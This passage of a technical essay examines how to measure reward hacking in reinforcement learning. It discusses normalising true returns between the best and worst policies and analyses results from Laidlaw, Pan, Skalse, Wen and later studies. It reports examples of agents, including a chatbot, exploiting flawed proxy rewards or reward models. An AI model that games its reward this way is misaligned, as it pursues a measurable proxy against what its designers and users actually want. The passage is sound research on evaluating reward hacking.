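Staying near a base policy can work much better than the stopping rule did. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy with a χ² penalty for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure. The agents achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic control, 86% in glucose monitoring and 11% in pandemic mitigation. In the tomato gridworld, they did better than agents trained on the true reward. However, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer couldn't identify without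 knowing the true reward.

#### Asking for more information instead of stopping

Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the threshold to decide when to learn more about the true reward. When the next step fails the test, the designer collects better information, such as expert judgements, to get a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ. Training then continues until another step fails. They prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests for information, if the angle bound is always valid and can be made as small as necessary. This would prevent most of the loss in return caused by stopping permanently, but it still requires a trustworthy bound at every stage.

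## Measuring when the best and worst policies are unknown

Value iteration can find the best and worst policies only in environments small enough to list every state, which rules out traffic simulators and language models. In larger environments, a researcher can train one agent on the true reward and another on its negation, then use their true returns as the ends of the scale. Both ends are estimates, because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

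### How errors at the two ends move the score

No policy can earn more than max J0 or less than min J0. The best policy found in training therefore has a return at or below the true maximum, and the worst has a return at or above the true minimum, so the estimated range is too narrow. (This assumes accurate measurement of each return. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates can overstate the maximum, so it is safer to test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes.)

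Suppose the true return can range from 0 to 100. Training an agent on a proxy first raises its true return to 80, then lowers it to 30.

| Best return found | Worst return found | Peak score | Final score | Drop height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Underestimating the maximum raises the scores, and overestimating the minimum lowers them. If the search misses a share b of the range at the top and a share a at the bottom, a true score of N becomes

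(N − a) / (1 − a − b).

Drop height is a difference between two scores, so too narrow a range always exaggerates it by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b).

An error in the estimated worst or best return distorts scores most near that end of the scale. If true returns range from 0 to 100, a policy with a return of 5 should score 0.05. It scores 0.06 if the best return found is 80, but −0.19 if the worst return found is 20. A researcher testing whether a proxy leads to the worst case therefore most needs a good estimate of the minimum. A score below 0 or above 1 proves that an endpoint was wrong, and the new return should replace that endpoint. The endpoints can still be wrong when all scores fall between 0 and 1.

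The reward function sometimes sets outer limits on the return. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between 0 and 100, whether or not any policy reaches those values. These limits give a range for each measure, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would. Combined with the last row of the table, they put the final score between 10/80 and 30/80, or 0.13 and 0.38, and the drop height between 0.50 and 0.83.

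An agent trained on the negated reward can also find a minimum that the designer would not consider the worst outcome. In the glucose simulator used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the true reward penalises health risk at every step, but all rewards are zero after the simulated patient dies. Unless death itself carries a large enough penalty, the lowest return comes from keeping the patient alive and dangerously ill.

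#### When nobody has estimated the minimum

The traffic results of Laidlaw and colleagues include a return for training on the true reward (−930) but none for training on its negation. The base policy earned −2,280 and the proxy-trained policy −57,380. If we take −930 as the best return and the proxy-trained policy is the worst possible, it scores 0 and the base policy scores 0.976. If the worst possible return is instead −114,760, double the proxy-trained policy's, the proxy-trained policy scores 0.50 and the base policy 0.988. The published figures fit both cases, so we can't tell whether the proxy-trained policy is at the bottom of the scale or halfway up.

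The estimate of the maximum was also too low in at least one task. In the tomato gridworld, training on the true reward gave a return of 8.54, but an agent trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty reached 9.17. If the base policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 1, that agent scores 1.24. Using 9.17 as the maximum instead raises the score of the agent trained on the proxy without a penalty from −1.31 to −1.06.

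### Nine proxies in four larger environments

Three of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks come from an earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and checked whether larger networks earned less true reward.

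| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
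| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five proxies. For four of them, it fell suddenly at some network size, when the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In the COVID-19 simulation, for example, larger networks tightened restrictions sooner. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed rules before the public could see much sign of infection, which is politically damaging.

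These counts would be the same on a normalised scale, because normalising only shifts and rescales the returns. But Pan and colleagues reported raw true rewards and trained no agent on the true reward or its negation. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a traffic agent lost 5% or 95% of the available range, or whether the traffic falls were worse than the COVID-19 one.

Results on the same task may need different endpoints if the studies define the true reward differently. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues took the perspective of a patient who cannot afford much treatment. Their true reward was the expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and the proxy was health risk. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues later used health as the true reward and cost as the proxy,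 so the best policy in one study could be a poor one in the other.

#### Other ways of adding optimisation pressure

Whether a proxy is judged harmful can also depend on how the experimenter increases optimisation. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues varied both training length and network size. With a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward, then fell as training continued. This is the pattern expected under Goodhart's law, yet the same proxy apparently counts as harmless in the table, which is based on network size.

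In the traffic task they also changed how finely the agent could control acceleration. With finer control, the agent earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. Coarse control rules out some policies, which narrows the range of possible returns. To compare scores across levels of control, a researcher should use the range for the finest level throughout. Otherwise part of any change in the score comes from changes in the endpoints. Network size raises the same problem, because larger networks can represent more policies.

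#### Labels in place of a scale

Pan and colleagues also built a test for methods of detecting bad policies. To decide which policies were bad, one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of other policies. They dropped the ambiguous ones, and 38 of the remaining 74 were problematic.

The labels may not match the table above. Two of the traffic proxies gave too little weight to one part of the true reward, and the researcher labelled most of the policies trained on each as problematic (7 of 10 and 9 of 12). But the true reward fell as network size increased under only one of them. A label that depends on the other policies in the collection can also change when someone adds better or worse ones.

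### Estimating a reward distance in a continuous task

Comparing rewards instead of policies avoids the search for the best and worst policies, because a STARC distance can normalise by the length of the reward vector. In a continuous environment, however, the distance has to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where 11 numbers describe the state and 2 the action. They compared four other rewards with a true reward based on the distance to the target and a penalty for large actions.

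| Reward compared with the true reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Angle implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 | 53 degrees |
| True reward with a second, less valuable target | Small | 1.26 | 78 degrees |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 | 87 degrees |
| Negated true reward | 2 | 1.71 | 117 degrees |

(These distances run from 0 to 2, because Skalse and colleagues did not halve them here.)

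The estimates put the four rewards in the right order, but the first estimate is badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest the error arises because the calculation adds absolute values, so noise in either direction increases the distance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negated reward was too small.

Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would explain both errors. Noise vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to each other, so adding them moves the angle between any two rewards towards 90 degrees and the distance towards 1.41. If only a share ρ of each vector's squared length is signal, the cosine of the angle is multiplied by ρ. The first row implies a ρ of about 0.60 and the last about 0.46, so roughly half of each vector's squared length may have been noise. The estimate for the random reward was nearly right because that reward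 was already close to perpendicular.

Such estimates are good enough to choose the closest of several candidate rewards, but risky when the size of the distance matters. A designer who used 53 degrees as the bound in the early-stopping rule would halt training once the gain per unit of distance fell below 80% of its starting rate, even though training with this reward could safely have continued to the end.

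### Language models

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. For any fixed scoring function, one of them has the lowest score, but nobody has a scoring function that is reliable on all of them.

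Researchers usually use a large reward model in place of human judgement. The model is trained on fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for very strange text may be unreliable. An agent trained to minimise those scores would search for such text, and the minimum it found might reflect the reward model's errors rather than a terrible answer. The maximum has the same problem. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their chatbot on the reward model they used as the true reward, because they found that the chatbot could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

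#### A reference policy in place of the minimum

One way to keep the endpoints meaningful is to consider only policies close to the initial model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula for normalised regret, but takes the maximum and minimum only over policies whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model is below a limit λ. If the scores of the initial model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two extremes lie σ√(2λ) above and below the initial average. The initial model is then midway between them, with a regret of 0.5.

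Wen and colleagues found this regret too hard to compute, because the optimal policy is unknown and the divergence is difficult to control in training. They replaced it with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

(J0(π) − J0(initial)) / (J0(π\*) − J0(initial)).

Here π is the policy trained on the proxy and π\* is the policy trained on the stand-in true reward with the same settings. (The paper's sentence below the formula lists the two policies in the opposite order, which must be a slip.) The initial model scores 0, and a policy as good as π\* scores 1. Because both policies are trained with the same settings, weak training holds both back, so some of the error should cancel.

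In the normal case, if π\* reaches the maximum, this ratio equals 2N − 1, where N is the policy's score on a scale from the worst true return (0) to the best (1). A ratio of 0.6 then corresponds to a score of 0.8. The conversion fails if the initial model already writes good responses, because its return is then much closer to the best than to the worst.

The ratio's name is misleading, because a higher value means a better policy. Wen and colleagues measure "policy regret" by this ratio, so their finding that more accurate reward models go with higher regret means that more accurate reward models go with better policies.

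They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each on human preference data with a different share of the preferences reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it preferred the right one of two responses. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to very different policies.

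Whether the true score fell depended partly on which model stood in for the true reward. With best-of-n sampling, the score hardly fell when the stand-in was the model trained on unaltered preferences, but it fell under nearly every proxy when the stand-in was a model trained with 15% of the preferences reversed. Since all ten models share an origin, they probably share some errors, and this method treats any error common to the proxy and the stand-in as correct.

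#### Success rates

On tasks where a program can check the answer, the true reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true return is then the share of tasks solved, so its limits are known to be 0 and 1 without any training.

A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but the range that policies can reach may be narrower. If a fifth of the problems in a test are faulty and nobody can solve them, the best possible success rate is 0.8. The worst is usually 0, because a model can leave every answer blank. A policy that solves 60% of all the problems is then 0.75 of the way from the worst rate to the best. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives about 0.25, but that is the score of a random reference policy, not the minimum.

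The greater weakness is that a success rate doesn't measure most of what could go wrong. For example, a coding agent that does nothing and one that deletes the user's files both score 0. The worst and best true returns are certain only because the true reward is defined this narrowly.

#### Does evidence from small environments carry over?

A common objection to applying the small-environment results to language models is that language models are trained very differently. Value iteration considers every action in every state, while a language model learns from a sample of its own responses. Each update changes weights that affect its answers to many other prompts, so the path may be far from steepest ascent. Training also starts from a model that gives almost every possible response a tiny probability, rather than from uniformly random behaviour, so in the geometric picture it starts very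 close to the surface of the polytope, where the true return can fall early.

The objection is a strong reason not to expect other settings to match the random environments, where true return fell on about one curve in five. It is a weaker objection to the score, which depends only on the final policy's return and the two endpoints, however the policy was trained. Gao and colleagues also directly measured curves in language models where true return rises and then falls, so the evidence for this pattern does not come only from small environments.

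The usual language-model task is simpler than a gridworld in one respect. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a single response to a prompt has no later states to affect, so the complications of long tasks don't arise. They expected this to change once models held longer conversations or used tools, as many now do.

### Endpoints in recent studies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. In its main plots, a reference policy scores 0, a policy trained on the true reward scores 1, and any score below −1 appears as −1. This hides the differences between very poor policies. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained agents would appear at −1 in all four tasks. An appendix gives the unscaled returns.

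The researchers shortened training to save time, then checked the upper endpoint by confirming that an agent trained on the true reward still came within a standard deviation of the highest achievable return. They used the lowest possible return only in their three small random environments, each with 729 deterministic policies that a computer can check one by one. They used it to draw a comparison line for their method's regret, not to score the proxies.

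*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) measures rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. It also reports a "worst-case" return, which is a given policy's lowest return under any reward function with a set correlation to the proxy. This differs from the bottom of the normalised scale, which is the lowest return of any policy under the true reward. The researchers left runs out of the average return if the agent reached situations that the reference policy never visits, and reported how often such situations occurred. The excluded runs may include the worst outcomes.

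Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The paper defines misalignment as the average absolute gap between the proxy and true rewards in the situations an agent visits. This gap has no fixed relation to the true return. An idle agent has a gap of 0 if both rewards give it nothing, no matter how much true reward it could have earned. Adding 5 to every proxy reward in a task that never ends would change the gap without changing the agent's behaviour.

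| Study | What scores 0 | What scores 1 | Does the measure use the lowest true return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No scale | No scale | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | No scale, but the base policy is the threshold for hacking | No scale | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Initial model | Model trained on the stand-in true reward | In the definition, but not in the experiments |
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | Reference policy | Policy trained on the true reward | Only in three tiny environments |
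| *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* | Reference policy | One standard deviation above the reference policy | No |
| Singha | No gap between the rewards | A gap of one unit of reward | No |

None of these measures places a result from a large task on the full range from the worst to the best true return. In the simulators, the true reward is a known formula, so one could estimate the worst return with one more set of training runs that reverses the sign of that reward. Laidlaw and colleagues already train agents on the true reward in four of their five tasks, so the extra runs would take about as much compute as those.
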